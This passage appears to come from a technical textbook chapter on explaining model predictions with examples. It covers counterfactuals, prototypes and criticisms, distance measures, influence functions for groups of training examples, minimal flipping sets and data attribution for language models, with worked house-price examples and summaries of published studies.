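Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *Twin Systems for DeepCBR*, illustrate the differences with a farmer whose model predicts a grass yield of 23 tons for next week. A similar example would be a week two years ago with the same weather and fertiliser use, which yielded 22.5 tons. A counterfactual would be that doubling the fertiliser would raise the yield to 28 tons. A semi-factual would be that even with twice the fertiliser the yield would stay at 23 tons; knowing this could save the farmer money and spare the environment. The last two contradict each other, so at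 most one can be true of a given model. Psychologists have found that counterfactuals strengthen people's belief in a causal link and semi-factuals weaken it, so the choice between the two types matters even when both explanations are accurate.

### Choosing a distance

All of these searches depend on the distance. The table compares four training houses with the subject, using three measures:

| House | Band | Raw features | Weighted features | Feature scores |
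|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 m², park | upper | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| 82 m², no park | lower | 2.2 | 40.3 | 35.0 |
| 83 m², park | upper | 3.0 | 7.5 | 6.8 |
| 70 m², park | lower | 10.0 | 25.0 | 22.6 |

The raw distance is Euclidean, √(Δsize² + Δpark²), so a park counts as much as one square metre. By this measure, the house without a park is closer to the subject than the 83-square-metre house is, although the model predicts only 214 for the house without a park. Rescaling the columns could change the order, but the distances would still depend only on the data, so the neighbours would be the same for every model trained on the table.

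One way to include the model is to weight the features. The second measure multiplies each difference by the model's gradient at the subject, which is 2.5 per square metre and 40 for the park. This moves the house without a park to last place and changes the nearest counterfactual from the 82-square-metre house without a park to the 70-square-metre house with one. These weights are local, since they apply to one subject. Global weights are the same for every subject, so they would poorly fit a model in which the value of a park depends on size. According to *The Twin-System Approach as One Generic Solution for XAI* (2019), Nugent and Cunningham obtained local weights in 2005 with a procedure much like LIME's. They used the coefficients of the fitted linear model in the neighbour search, whereas LIME presents them as the explanation.

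The third measure compares feature scores. It computes the Shapley values of every house against the same reference (60 square metres, no park) and takes the distance between two houses' lists of values. The subject's list is 45 and 35, and the list for the house without a park is 44 and 0. Kenny and Keane's method COLE works this way with the attribution maps of neural networks. If the scores are faithful, the neighbours found this way are instances for which the model relied on similar features to a similar degree. The choice of neighbours depends on the reference because the scores do.

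Another measure of distance uses the model's internal representation. In a neural network, this is usually the distance between two instances in the last hidden layer, which Caruana and colleagues proposed in 1999. In a random forest, it can be the share of trees that put two instances in different leaves. In Karolczak's three-tree example in *Explainable AI*, two instances that share a leaf in only one tree are 2/3 apart. In the two-tree forest of the previous section, the subject would be at distance 0 from house B and 1/2 from each of houses A and C.

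Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, put 14 measures through three tests on image, text and table data. The first test compared the neighbour rankings from a trained model with those from the same model with random parameters. A measure that produces nearly the same ranking for both doesn't depend on what the model learned. The second test checked whether the nearest training instance belonged to the class that the model had predicted. For the third, they merged the original classes at random into two large ones and checked whether the nearest instance came from the subject's original class. The results for four of the measures were:

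| Measure | Depends on the model | Same class | Same original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in raw features | no | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | yes | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Influence function | yes | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Cosine of loss gradients | yes | 0.996 | 0.75 |

A loss gradient describes how training on an instance would change the model's parameters. The cosine compares only the directions of two such changes. Influence functions, which the next section covers, also depend on the size of the changes, and with them a few unusual training images with very large gradients came up as neighbours for all kinds of subjects.

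Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of gradients. Its near-perfect score for matching classes is less impressive than it looks, though. In logistic regression, they show, the measure equals

cos(r, r′) · cos(x, x′)

where r is the list of predicted probabilities minus the true label. The first factor can never be negative when two instances have the same label, but can be when the labels differ. The measure therefore uses the label that the test asks about. The third test is more informative, because the label factor alone did no better there than chance, and the cosine of gradients still came first. Distance in the last hidden layer did no better than raw features on that test, perhaps because a layer so close to the output keeps little besides the class.

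These are minimum requirements. A measure can depend on the model without reflecting how the model reached its output, and the class tests check whether an explanation looks sensible to people. A model might really treat a picture of a cat like its pictures of dogs, and a developer would want to know that.

Even with a good measure, people may not see why two instances count as similar. Most neighbours of the blue car in the previous section, for example, shared its colour but also many other features. Poché and colleagues describe a method by Nauta and co-workers that changes the hue or shape of one picture and measures how much the similarity falls. For tabular data, *This part looks alike this* (2025) marks the features that are important for both the subject and the instance shown with it. People without expertise need such help most. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert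 Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) reports that they struggled with COLE's neighbours in unfamiliar domains, especially when the model was wrong.

### Real and generated counterfactuals

A counterfactual can be a real instance from the data or one that an algorithm constructs. For the subject, the nearest real house in the lower band that is also near a park has 70 square metres. An algorithm can construct one of 71.9 square metres, with a prediction of 229.75, just below the threshold. The constructed house is closer to the subject and locates the boundary more precisely, but the real house is known to be possible.

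When there are many features, a real instance from the other class usually differs from the subject in dozens of them, so a reader can't tell which differences count. Poché and colleagues quote Keane and co-workers' conclusion that "good natural counterfactuals are hard to find", because most datasets are too sparse. A generated counterfactual can change only one or two features, but the result may be implausible. In images, the smallest change that alters the output is often an adversarial perturbation, a pattern of tiny pixel changes that meets the definition of a counterfactual but explains nothing to viewers because they can't see it. Generators based on neural networks are designed to avoid this by producing realistic pictures, but as of 2023, Poché and colleagues found that even the latest didn't do so consistently. Using these generators also means explaining one opaque model with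 another.

Some methods start from real instances and adapt them. Keane and Smyth's begins by searching the data for pairs of instances that have different outcomes and differ in at most two features. It then works in three steps:

1. Find the instance nearest to the subject that belongs to such a pair.
2. Look up the features in which it differs from its partner.
3. Give the subject the partner's values for those features, and run the model to check that the output changes.

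Suppose the data include two houses of 79 square metres, one near a park and in the upper band, the other not near a park and in the lower band. Copying this difference to the subject gives a house of 80 square metres that is not near a park, for which the model predicts 210. Every value in the new instance occurs in the data, which Keane and colleagues present as a guarantee against implausible values. The combination may still be implausible, because a value that is normal for the partner may be odd for the subject.

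A related method for time series, Native Guide, starts from the nearest real series of another class and uses it to change one continuous stretch of the series being explained. It can show, for example, which part of a normal heartbeat recording would have to change for a model to classify it as abnormal. In experiments on several datasets, it produced plausible counterfactuals where methods that only minimised distance often failed to.

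Someone who wants a different outcome also needs a change they can make. Suppose the model predicts 220 for an 85-square-metre house with no park nearby. Adding five square metres would move the house into the upper band, and so would a nearby park. The owner can build an extension but not a park, so the algorithm should let the owner mark features as fixed. If it offers several counterfactuals, they should also differ meaningfully, because extensions of 5, 6 and 7 square metres are effectively the same suggestion. Even a feasible change that alters the model's prediction may not alter the sale price.

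### Prototypes and criticisms

Prototypes represent a whole dataset or class, so they can be chosen without reference to the instance whose prediction is being explained. A criticism is an instance that the prototypes represent badly. In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (2016), Kim, Khanna and Koyejo argued that people who see only prototypes will underestimate how varied the data are. Their method, MMD-critic, selects both prototypes and criticisms.

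It requires a kernel k(x, x′), a similarity that is 1 for identical instances and falls towards 0 with distance. For n data instances x and m prototypes z, the method minimises the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD² = (1/n²)·ΣΣ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm)·ΣΣ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²)·ΣΣ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The first term is the average similarity within the data, which doesn't depend on the prototypes. The second lowers the discrepancy when the prototypes are similar to many instances, and the third raises it when the prototypes are similar to each other. If the prototypes are distributed exactly like the data, the discrepancy is 0.

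Checking every possible set would take too long, so the algorithm is greedy. It repeatedly adds the instance that gives the lowest discrepancy when combined with those already chosen, until it has m prototypes.

For example, with ten houses of 50, 52, 54, 80, 82, 84, 110, 112, 114 and 140 square metres and the kernel exp(−(difference/10)²), the algorithm's three prototypes are the houses of 52, 82 and 112 square metres, the middle of each group of three. The discrepancy is 0.68 with only the 82-square-metre house, 0.18 with two prototypes and 0.015 with all three. Choosing the houses of 80, 82 and 84 square metres instead would give 0.65, hardly better than the 82-square-metre house alone.

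To find criticisms, the method uses the witness function:

witness(x) = (1/n)·Σ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m)·Σ k(x, zⱼ)

The witness function at x is the average similarity of x to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. Lloyd and Ghahramani (2015), in *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests*, had used it to find where a statistical model misrepresents data. A large positive value means that the prototypes under-represent the region around x, and a large negative value means that they over-represent it. For the ten houses, the witness function is 0.10 at 140 square metres and about −0.04 everywhere else, so the 140-square-metre house is the criticism. When the method selects several criticisms, an extra term favours ones that differ from each other.

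Whether an instance counts as a criticism depends on the number of prototypes. Asked for a fourth prototype, the algorithm would pick the 140-square-metre house. The discrepancy would then rise from 0.015 to 0.028, because a quarter of the prototypes would represent a tenth of the data. In slides on the paper, Jitkrittum (2017) reproduces the guarantee that a greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best possible score. The guarantee requires that adding a prototype never makes the score worse, but the fourth prototype would do so here. For ten instances, a similarity below about 0.00085 between any two would be enough to meet this requirement, but neighbouring houses in the example have a similarity of 0.96. The greedy choice still worked well in this example, even though the guarantee doesn't apply.

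Giving the 140-square-metre house a smaller weight would have solved the problem, and *SPOT* (2021) describes methods that learn a weight for each prototype. *UniPROT* (2026) instead keeps the weights equal, on the grounds that importance scores can favour majority classes and leave minority classes with poor prototypes. The better choice depends on whether the reader wants an accurate summary of the data or a fair view of its smaller groups.

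The prototypes described so far explain the data, not a model. DEEL's software documentation, *Prototypes*, points out that the same search in a model's internal representation finds prototypes relevant to the model. Developers can also run the model on the prototypes and criticisms and look for mistakes, which takes far less time than checking the whole dataset. For a single prediction, the explanation can be that the subject is closer to a prototype of one class than to any prototype of the other.

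### Choosing supporting and opposing examples as a set

The best individual examples can be redundant when shown together, like the houses of 80, 82 and 84 square metres. *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) describes a spam filter that correctly flagged a text message about a "secret admirer". The four training messages with the most influence on this prediction were copies of the same text with different phone numbers. One of them would have been enough to show a reader that the filter had seen this message before.

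AIDE starts from an estimate of each training example's influence. An example supports the prediction if removing it would increase the model's loss on the subject, and opposes it if removing it would reduce the loss. AIDE combines this with the example's label, which gives four groups. For a picture that the model classified as a fish rather than a dog, they are:

| Group | Influence | Label | What the examples suggest |
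|---|---|---|---|
| Support | supports | fish | it looks like these fish |
| Support by contrast | supports | dog | a dog would look more like these |
| Oppose | opposes | dog | it also looks like these dogs |
| Oppose by contrast | opposes | fish | a fish would look more like these |

Within each group, AIDE keeps only examples whose influence is extreme compared with the rest of the training data. It then builds a set E of k examples greedily to maximise

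Σ [ α·|influence| + β·proximity ] + γ·diversity

where the sum runs over the examples in E, proximity is an example's similarity to the subject in the model's representation, and diversity is 1 minus the average similarity between the chosen examples. Proximity matters because mislabelled or odd training examples can have a large influence on almost every prediction. Nematov and colleagues didn't want to exclude such examples altogether, since an odd example may be just what explains an odd subject. They set α to 0.2, β to 0.8 and γ to 0.5.

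The groups AIDE shows depend on why the reader wants an explanation. For a prediction that seems correct, it shows the two supporting groups. For an ambiguous one it shows Support and Oppose, and for a wrong one all four. In one case, a model classified a fish as a dog. Support contained dogs photographed with people, and Oppose contained fish photographed with people. The fish in Support by contrast were photographed without people. This suggested that the model was using the presence of a person as evidence of a dog. The model also misclassified other pictures of people with fish.

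To test AIDE more systematically, Nematov and colleagues planted labelling rules in the spam data. For one rule, they added 110 French messages, 88 labelled spam and 22 labelled not spam. A good explanation for a French message should then show French spam as support and the exceptions, French messages labelled not spam, as opposition. Across three such rules, 88% to 99% of AIDE's supporting examples followed the rule, and 80% to 90% of its opposing examples were exceptions to it. Ranking by influence alone found exceptions about as well (74% to 91%), but it was clearly worse at finding followers of one rule, which labelled short messages with a question mark as spam (52%, against 88% for AIDE). RelatIF, which plays down examples with a high loss, found few exceptions (10% to 25%), because exceptions to a rule are the examples that a model fits badly.

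Another test measured whether similar subjects get similar explanations. On the spam data, the correlation between the two kinds of similarity was 0.91 for AIDE and RelatIF and 0.79 for influence alone. Both tests favour a method that gives proximity a large weight. A plain nearest-neighbour search would probably also return French messages for a French subject, and similar neighbours for similar subjects, but the comparison didn't include one. The results therefore show that AIDE improves on pure influence rankings, but not how much of the improvement, if any, comes from influence. In a survey of 33 volunteers, over 80% rated AIDE as effective, but the volunteers saw no other method to compare it with.

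### Whether neighbours justify a prediction

The house model contains no training houses, so "the model predicts 250 because similar houses sold for about 250" is false. This is Dodge's (2022) main objection, in *Position*, to explaining with similar examples. Dodge argues that such an explanation is sound only if the model is k-nearest neighbours or something like it. For other models, Dodge says, it implies a structure that the model doesn't have, and a designer who uses it is "lying to people".

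An explanation that cites similar people can contradict the prediction it is meant to explain. Dodge and colleagues built a system that explained predictions of whether a defendant would reoffend by citing people in the training data with identical features. For 16% of the test cases, fewer than half of those people had the outcome that the model predicted. A defendant could be told that they will probably reoffend and that most people with identical features did not. The prediction may still be right, because the model also learns from people who are not identical, and a handful of identical ones may be unrepresentative, but then the identical people are not the reason for the prediction.

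Dodge also objects that the same distance can have different effects on the prediction. Shrinking the subject from 80 to 74 square metres leaves it in the upper band, but another six moves it to the lower one. A list of neighbours doesn't show which case applies to the subject. Features missing from the table make this worse, because two houses that look alike in size and park may differ in everything else that affects their price. Showing neighbours may also be impractical because the training data is private, and removing names doesn't always prevent readers from identifying people.

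The objection is right about the word "because", but it doesn't apply equally to every kind of example. Anyone can run the model to check that a house of 70 square metres near a park gets a lower-band prediction, and this counterfactual makes no claim about how the model works inside. Dodge's preferred alternatives include stating which change in a single feature would alter the decision, which is effectively a counterfactual.

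Keane and colleagues also defend the use of similar examples. In what they call a twin system, a neural network makes the predictions and a k-nearest-neighbour model trained on the same data explains them. The neighbour search multiplies each of the network's internal activations by its connection weight to the predicted class, so two instances are close when the same activations contributed to their predictions. With this distance, the neighbour model's predictions match the network's more closely, which they take as evidence that it has captured the network's decision process. They add that the neighbour model can imitate a curved function everywhere, whereas LIME needs a new linear model for each subject.

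Matching outputs are weaker evidence than that, because two models can agree on every test case and compute their answers in entirely different ways. The match does justify treating the neighbours as an approximation, like LIME's linear model, which is not how the network works either. Anyone who rejects twin systems for this reason should also reject LIME. A designer who uses a twin system should report how often the twin and the network agree, and should not show neighbours when they disagree about the case being explained.

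A stricter response is to use a model that does compare cases. The neighbour classifiers and forests of the previous section do this, and so do part-prototype networks such as ProtoPNet. ProtoPNet compares patches of an image with learned prototype patches and adds up the weighted similarities to score each class. After training its prototypes, it replaces them with the nearest patches from the training images so that people can look at them. The comparison is then part of the calculation, but people may not recognise it, since the network computes similarity in its own representation. A survey of such models, *This looks like what?* (2025), found that the main concern in the literature was the quality and number of the prototypes.

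Neighbours are also useful without any claim about how the model works. *How Case Based Reasoning Explained Neural Networks* (2019) shows a handwritten 6 that a network classified as a 0. The nearest training images, measured in the network's representation, look like 6s but were labelled 0. Labelling errors are therefore a likely cause of the mistake, whether or not the network compares images. To confirm this, a developer would have to relabel or remove those images, retrain the network and check whether it still classifies the 6 as a 0.

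## Measuring the effect of a group of training examples

The group effect of the mislabelled images is the change that retraining without them would make to the network's output for the handwritten 6. For any set S of training examples, the group effect is

effect(S) = f(θ without S) − f(θ)

Here θ denotes the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and "θ without S" denotes the parameters after retraining on the remaining data. The target f can be the model's prediction for one subject, or its loss (a measure of error) on one subject or a whole test set.

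Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so even retraining on the same data would change the outputs a little. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, therefore trained five networks with each group and five without it, and compared the averages.

### Why single effects do not add up

Suppose a lender uses a one-nearest-neighbour model, which copies the outcome of the most similar past case. The two cases nearest to a new applicant are identical and both borrowers defaulted, so the model rejects the applicant. The next nearest borrower repaid. If the lender deletes one of the identical cases, the model still rejects the applicant because the other is now the nearest. If the lender deletes both, the model approves. Each case has an effect of zero on its own, so ranking cases by their individual effects would put these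 two level with thousands of irrelevant ones, even though together they determine the decision. Similarly, changing either feature value alone in the expression 1 OR 1 doesn't change the result.

Adding up individual effects can also overstate the effect of the group. Suppose that the nearest borrower defaulted, the second repaid and the third defaulted. Deleting only the nearest borrower changes the decision from rejection to approval, and deleting only the second changes nothing. But deleting both makes the third borrower the nearest, so the model still rejects the applicant.

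Hu and colleagues call these two patterns amplification and cancellation, and show that both occur even in linear regression. For c identical copies of a training example, they prove that

effect of removing all c copies = [ c·(1 − h) / (1 − c·h) ] · effect of removing one

where h is the example's leverage, the weight that its own label has in the model's prediction for it. The factor in brackets is always larger than c.

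This is easy to check with the simplest regression, which predicts the average price for every house. Suppose the table holds ten houses with an average price of 250, and two of them sold for 350 each. Every label has a weight of 1/10, so the leverage h is 0.1. Removing one of the two expensive houses lowers the prediction by 11.1, to 238.9. Removing both lowers it by 25, to 225, which is 2.25 times as much. If two identical examples each had a leverage of 0.49, removing both would have 51 times the effect of removing one. Leverage gets that high when there are almost no other examples in that part of the data.

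### Estimating an effect without retraining

A table of only 1,000 rows contains almost 500,000 pairs, so nobody can retrain for every group. Influence functions estimate the effect from the trained model alone. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought them into machine learning in 2017. The derivation, as Heo, Yun and colleagues set it out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), has three steps:

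1. **Reweighting.** Training minimises the average loss (1/N)·Σ ℓᵢ(θ) over all N examples. Add ε·Σ ℓᵢ(θ), summed over the examples in S. With ε = 0 nothing changes, and with ε = −1/N the group's losses cancel out, which removes the group.
2. **Parameter shift.** At the minimum, the gradient of this objective is zero, and it stays zero as ε changes and the minimum moves. Differentiating this condition with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H·(dθ/dε) + Σ gᵢ = 0. Here gᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss, and H (the Hessian) holds the second derivatives of the average loss. A step of −1/N therefore moves the parameters by about (1/N)·H⁻¹·Σ gᵢ.
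3. **Change in the target.** Multiplying this shift by the gradient of f gives the estimate.

effect(S) ≈ (1/N) · ∇f · H⁻¹ · Σ gᵢ, summed over the examples in S

This formula depends on the group only through a sum over its members, so the estimate for a group always equals the sum of the estimates for its members. The estimates add up because steps 2 and 3 approximate two curves with straight lines, which is no evidence that the actual effects add up. The formula also requires a loss with usable derivatives, which the lender's nearest-neighbour model doesn't have.

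For the ten houses and a squared-error loss, H is 2 and each expensive house has a gradient of 2·(250 − 350) = −200. The estimated effect on the prediction is −10 for removing one expensive house and −20 for removing both. The actual effects are −11.1 and −25. Hu and colleagues point out that in linear regression even the estimate for a single example is too small, because it equals the actual effect multiplied by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage. The error is largest for unusual examples, which have high leverage, so the estimates can fail to rank the most influential example first.

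### How well the sum works

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested the sum on groups for which it seemed likely to be inaccurate. They trained logistic regression models on five datasets, including hospital readmissions, spam and handwritten digits. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. Many of the groups consisted of examples with similar features, similar gradients or a large influence on the same test case. They then retrained the model without each group in turn.

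The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, so the groups with the largest estimates usually had the largest effects. The estimated amounts were often far off. Most were too small, as with the ten houses, though this did not hold for groups whose removal lowered the loss on a test case. A developer who wants to know which data source matters most can use such a ranking, but it isn't enough for someone who wants to know how much a price would change.

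Koh and colleagues used the estimates in this way on a set of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers. The rank correlation between the estimates and the effects measured by retraining was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre of text. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict that worker's influence. High correlations are not guaranteed, because they also constructed groups in artificial data for which the influence estimate had the opposite sign from a more accurate approximation. They left open why the estimates are so much more accurate on real data, and whether the findings apply to neural networks.

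Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, improved the estimate of the parameter shift in two ways. If a group makes up a share p of the training data, they divide the first-order shift by 1 − p, because each remaining example counts for more once the group has gone. For the ten houses, this changes −20 to −20/0.8 = −25, which is exact. They also add a correction,

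[ p/(1 − p) ] · (I − H⁻¹·H_S) · first-order shift

where I is the identity matrix and H_S is the average Hessian of the examples in the group. The correction is zero when the loss curves in the same way for the group as for the whole dataset, as it does for the houses, and it grows with the size of the group.

For logistic regression on handwritten digits, the new estimate improved the correlation with retraining by over 55% when half of the training data was removed. For groups of digits from the same class, it improved the correlation by at least 15% at every group size. But on a small neural network with two hidden layers, neither the old estimate nor the new one correlated significantly with the actual effects.

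### Adding interactions between pairs

Heo and colleagues keep the first-order estimate of the parameter shift and improve the third step of the derivation, by taking account of how the target curves. If uᵢ = H⁻¹·gᵢ for each example and u_S is the sum of these over the group, their estimate is

effect(S) ≈ (1/N)·∇f·u_S + (1/2N²)·u_S·H_f·u_S

where H_f holds the second derivatives of the target. The first term is the old sum, and the second is new.

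To see what the new term adds, suppose the target is the squared error on a test house that sold for 240. The model predicts 250, so the squared error is 100.

| Expensive houses removed | Actual error | Estimate from the sum | Estimate with the new term |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| one | 1.2 | −100 | 0 |
| both | 225 | −300 | 100 |

Removing one expensive house moves the prediction almost to 240, and removing both moves it well past 240. The sum does not capture this overshoot and even gives negative errors, which are impossible. The new estimate is almost right for one house but still too low for both, because it uses a parameter shift of −20 instead of −25.

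Also using the shift from Basu and colleagues would give exactly 225. But in experiments by Heo and colleagues, adding Basu's correction to their own estimate either made little difference or substantially lowered its correlation with the results of retraining. They explain that a neural network's trained parameters don't necessarily change smoothly as the weight of a group changes, while typical targets, such as the loss on test data, change smoothly with the parameters.

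The new term is a sum over pairs of examples in the group. Each pair a and b contributes κ(a, b) = u_a·H_f·u_b, which is usually positive when the two examples push the model in similar directions. For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues prove that

κ(a, b) = (σ_a − y_a) · (σ_b − y_b) · similarity(x_a, x_b)

where σ is the predicted probability of label 1, y is the actual label (0 or 1), and the last factor compares the features of the two examples. The difference σ − y is negative for examples labelled 1 and positive for examples labelled 0. For two similar examples, κ is therefore positive if their labels agree and negative if they differ.

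Suppose the lender adds two past borrowers with almost the same income and debts to the training data. If both repaid, the second mostly repeats the evidence of the first, so together they reduce the loss by less than the sum of their separate effects. If one repaid and the other defaulted, the pair helps locate the boundary between the two outcomes and reduces the loss by more than the sum. Removing a pair with the same outcome raises the loss by more than the sum of the effects of removing each borrower alone, as with the two identical defaulters.

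Heo and colleagues checked their estimate by retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, from logistic regression on handwritten digits to the image network ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. For each combination they built 50 groups, each with a random training example and the examples for which the model gave the most similar outputs. Each group had 400 members, or 100 on one small dataset. The rank correlation between the plain sum and the actual effects ranged from strong to almost zero. The new estimate had a higher correlation in all six cases, by as much as 0.67.

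These results don't contradict those of Koh and colleagues, who tested only logistic regression. Their groups also varied in kind and size, which probably made the effects easier to rank than those of equally large groups of similar examples.

The pairwise term also helps to choose training data. Heo and colleagues selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples to train the language model Llama 3.1 8B, separately for each of seven tasks. When they selected using the pairwise term, the model's average score after training was 66.9, compared with 63.0 for a random selection and 57.3 for the examples with the highest individual influence. In smaller experiments with images, selecting by individual influence produced sets dominated by a few classes.

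AIDE, the method for choosing supporting and opposing examples, also penalizes redundancy, but its developers set the strength of the penalty by hand. In the pairwise method, the penalty follows from the formula. The pairwise method does not always make the best selection. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 52.7, while picking the texts most similar to the task scored 58.4. The selection experiment also does not test how accurate the estimated group effects are for Llama, because that would require retraining without particular groups.

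### Measuring lost information

Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, replace the change in the loss with a change in uncertainty. Their score for a group is

information loss(S) = entropy of f(x) without S − entropy of f(x) with all the data

Entropy measures how uncertain a value is. A trained network gives a single output for x, with no uncertainty, so the method approximates the network by a Gaussian process, a model that gives a range of plausible outputs for every input. The score then depends only on how much wider this range becomes when the group is left out of training.

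A group's score isn't the sum of its members' scores, because entropy is defined with a logarithm. In the ten-house model, the variance of the estimated average is inversely proportional to the number of houses. Removing one house raises the entropy by ½·ln(10/9) = 0.053, and removing two raises it by ½·ln(10/8) = 0.112, slightly more than double.

These numbers are the same whichever houses are removed, because the uncertainty does not depend on their prices. The score can therefore identify the examples that made the model's estimate precise, but it cannot show whether they raised or lowered it. Someone who wants to know why a prediction is high still needs to measure how removing the examples changes it.

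In the first of three tests, Tailor and colleagues removed the highest-scoring training examples with the same label as a test case, retrained the model, and checked whether it got the test case wrong. On pictures of clothing, removing the sets chosen by their method caused more mistakes than removing those chosen by any other method. On CIFAR-10, another method, TRAK, did almost as well, and on a language task, influence functions did better when the sets were small.

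In the second test, the researchers put a small black-and-white pattern in the corner of 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and changed the labels of those images. The network learned to misclassify any picture with the pattern, and for each such picture the researchers knew which 50 training images were responsible. Information loss ranked all 50 at the top, while influence functions found only 5.8% of them, perhaps partly because removing one of 50 images with the same pattern hardly changes the network. But simply comparing the network's internal representations found 98.5%, so a good measure of similarity is enough to do well on this test.

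The third test was to choose a small training set that is informative as a whole. Tailor and colleagues used a related score, information gain, which measures how much uncertainty a set would remove if the model had no other data. A network trained on the 500 images they selected this way, 1% of CIFAR-10, reached 35.3% accuracy, compared with 30.8% for 500 random images and 23.2% for the 500 images with the highest influence scores. Unbalanced classes caused much of the influence scores' shortfall, but balancing the classes did not close the gap to information gain.

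### The smallest set that flips a prediction

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, start from an effect, a flipped prediction, and look for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would cause it. Their basic algorithm ranks the training examples by their estimated influence on the predicted probability, then adds up the estimates from the top of the list until the total is large enough to move the prediction across the decision threshold. An improved version updates the model as if that set had been removed, recomputes the estimates and looks for a smaller set within the first one. For movie reviews, this reduced the average size of the set from 247 examples to 151.

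Yang and colleagues tested the improved version on logistic regression models that classify texts by the words they contain:

| Task | Test cases with a set found | Test cases flipped after retraining | Average size of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 78% | 78% | 151 |
| Essay grades | 12% | 11% | 134 |
| Joy or sadness | 91% | 91% | 345 |
| Hate speech | 67% | 60% | 415 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 99% | 91% | 177 |

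When the algorithm found a set, removing it and retraining the model nearly always flipped the prediction. Some sets were small even though the model had been confident, so a set's size can show that a prediction is fragile when the predicted probability does not. Retraining can confirm that removing a set flips the prediction, but it can't rule out that a smaller set would also work.

Hu and colleagues studied a search that removes the most influential example, refits the model, reranks the remaining examples and repeats. In all their experiments, which included a small neural network, the search found groups with larger effects, on average, than a single ranking did. It can still fail when examples have an effect only if they are removed together. In the lender's model, the search would have little reason to remove either of the two identical defaulters first, because removing just one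 changes nothing.

For neural networks, the time the search takes is another obstacle. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) looks for changes to training labels that would flip a network's prediction. On one small dataset, the four influence-function methods considered for comparison took from just under an hour to 70 hours per test case, not counting any retraining.

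Yang and colleagues suggest that people could use flipping sets to contest decisions. In one of their examples, a reviewer praised a film for rising above its "sex drugs and show tunes plot", but the model classified the review as negative. Removing one training review would have reversed the classification. That review criticised a different film as a "melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy", so the resemblance between the two reviews was superficial.

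The strength of such an argument depends on what the set contains. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines contestability as providing information that people can use to demand that a decision be revoked. On this account, the evidence is good enough if it shows a serious possibility of error that calls for a review. The rejected applicant would have such evidence if one of the two defaults in the lender's table was a recording mistake and the other a duplicate of it. If both records are correct, the applicant has learned only that the decision rests on two cases.

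A small set of training examples whose removal flips a decision is, by itself, a weak reason to overturn that decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) describes three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal: incorrect feature values, relevant facts that the model did not consider, and disagreement among equally well-supported models. A model retrained without the set disagrees with the original, but it doesn't meet the paper's standard for the third kind of evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues want the alternative models to be a random sample, chosen without regard to the person's feature values, and the search for a flipping set chooses deletions because they change this person's outcome.

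Such a search can make almost any prediction look fragile. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, found that for binary classifiers with a convex loss, changing the labels of fewer than 2% of the training examples could always flip a prediction. Several different sets of examples may also flip the same prediction, so the set an applicant is shown may not be the only basis for the decision.

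### Tracing the outputs of language models

By late 2026, researchers could compute influence scores for the data used to fine-tune language models with billions of parameters. For Llama 3.1 8B, Heo and colleagues needed 22 GPU-hours to process the gradients of 270,000 examples, then a few minutes for each task. Software such as the *dattri-LLM* library (2026) supports this work. Scoring the data from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, is much harder. Tailor and colleagues estimate that their method's preparatory pass takes about as much computation as one round of training on the same data. Pretraining often uses most of its text only about once, so preparing to score all of it could take roughly as much computation as the pretraining itself.

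The question "Where did this answer come from?" can also mean two things. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes finding sources that support an output from finding the training data that shaped it. The results can differ. Studies that trace facts have found influential documents that never state the fact in question but make the answer more likely through general associations. For example, a model might name Vienna as a composer's birthplace partly because its training data included texts about many other composers from Vienna. Those texts would help explain the output, but a reader could not use them to check it.

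Matlin and colleagues warn that the effect of removing documents together is not the sum of their scores. As an example, they describe an experiment in which Coalson and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter language model on a billion tokens of web text and used influence functions to find the documents that contributed most to toxic outputs. Removing the top 10% of documents and retraining reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse on perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text.

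Whole documents were the wrong unit because their scores mixed toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. Coalson and colleagues instead penalised the most influential clusters of tokens, about 2% of the text, during training. Toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level, with little loss of fluency. The method worked for models of up to a billion parameters, and the tokens selected with the small model also worked for the larger ones.

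Measuring a group's exact effect on a much larger model would require another pretraining run. Unlearning, which trains the finished model further to suppress what it learned from certain data, takes less compute, but Matlin and colleagues consider it an imperfect substitute. The suppressed behaviour can return after training on unrelated facts, and unlearning can damage related knowledge that the developers wanted to keep. A model that has unlearned a set of documents may therefore behave differently from one that never saw them.

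## Joining examples to feature-by-feature differences

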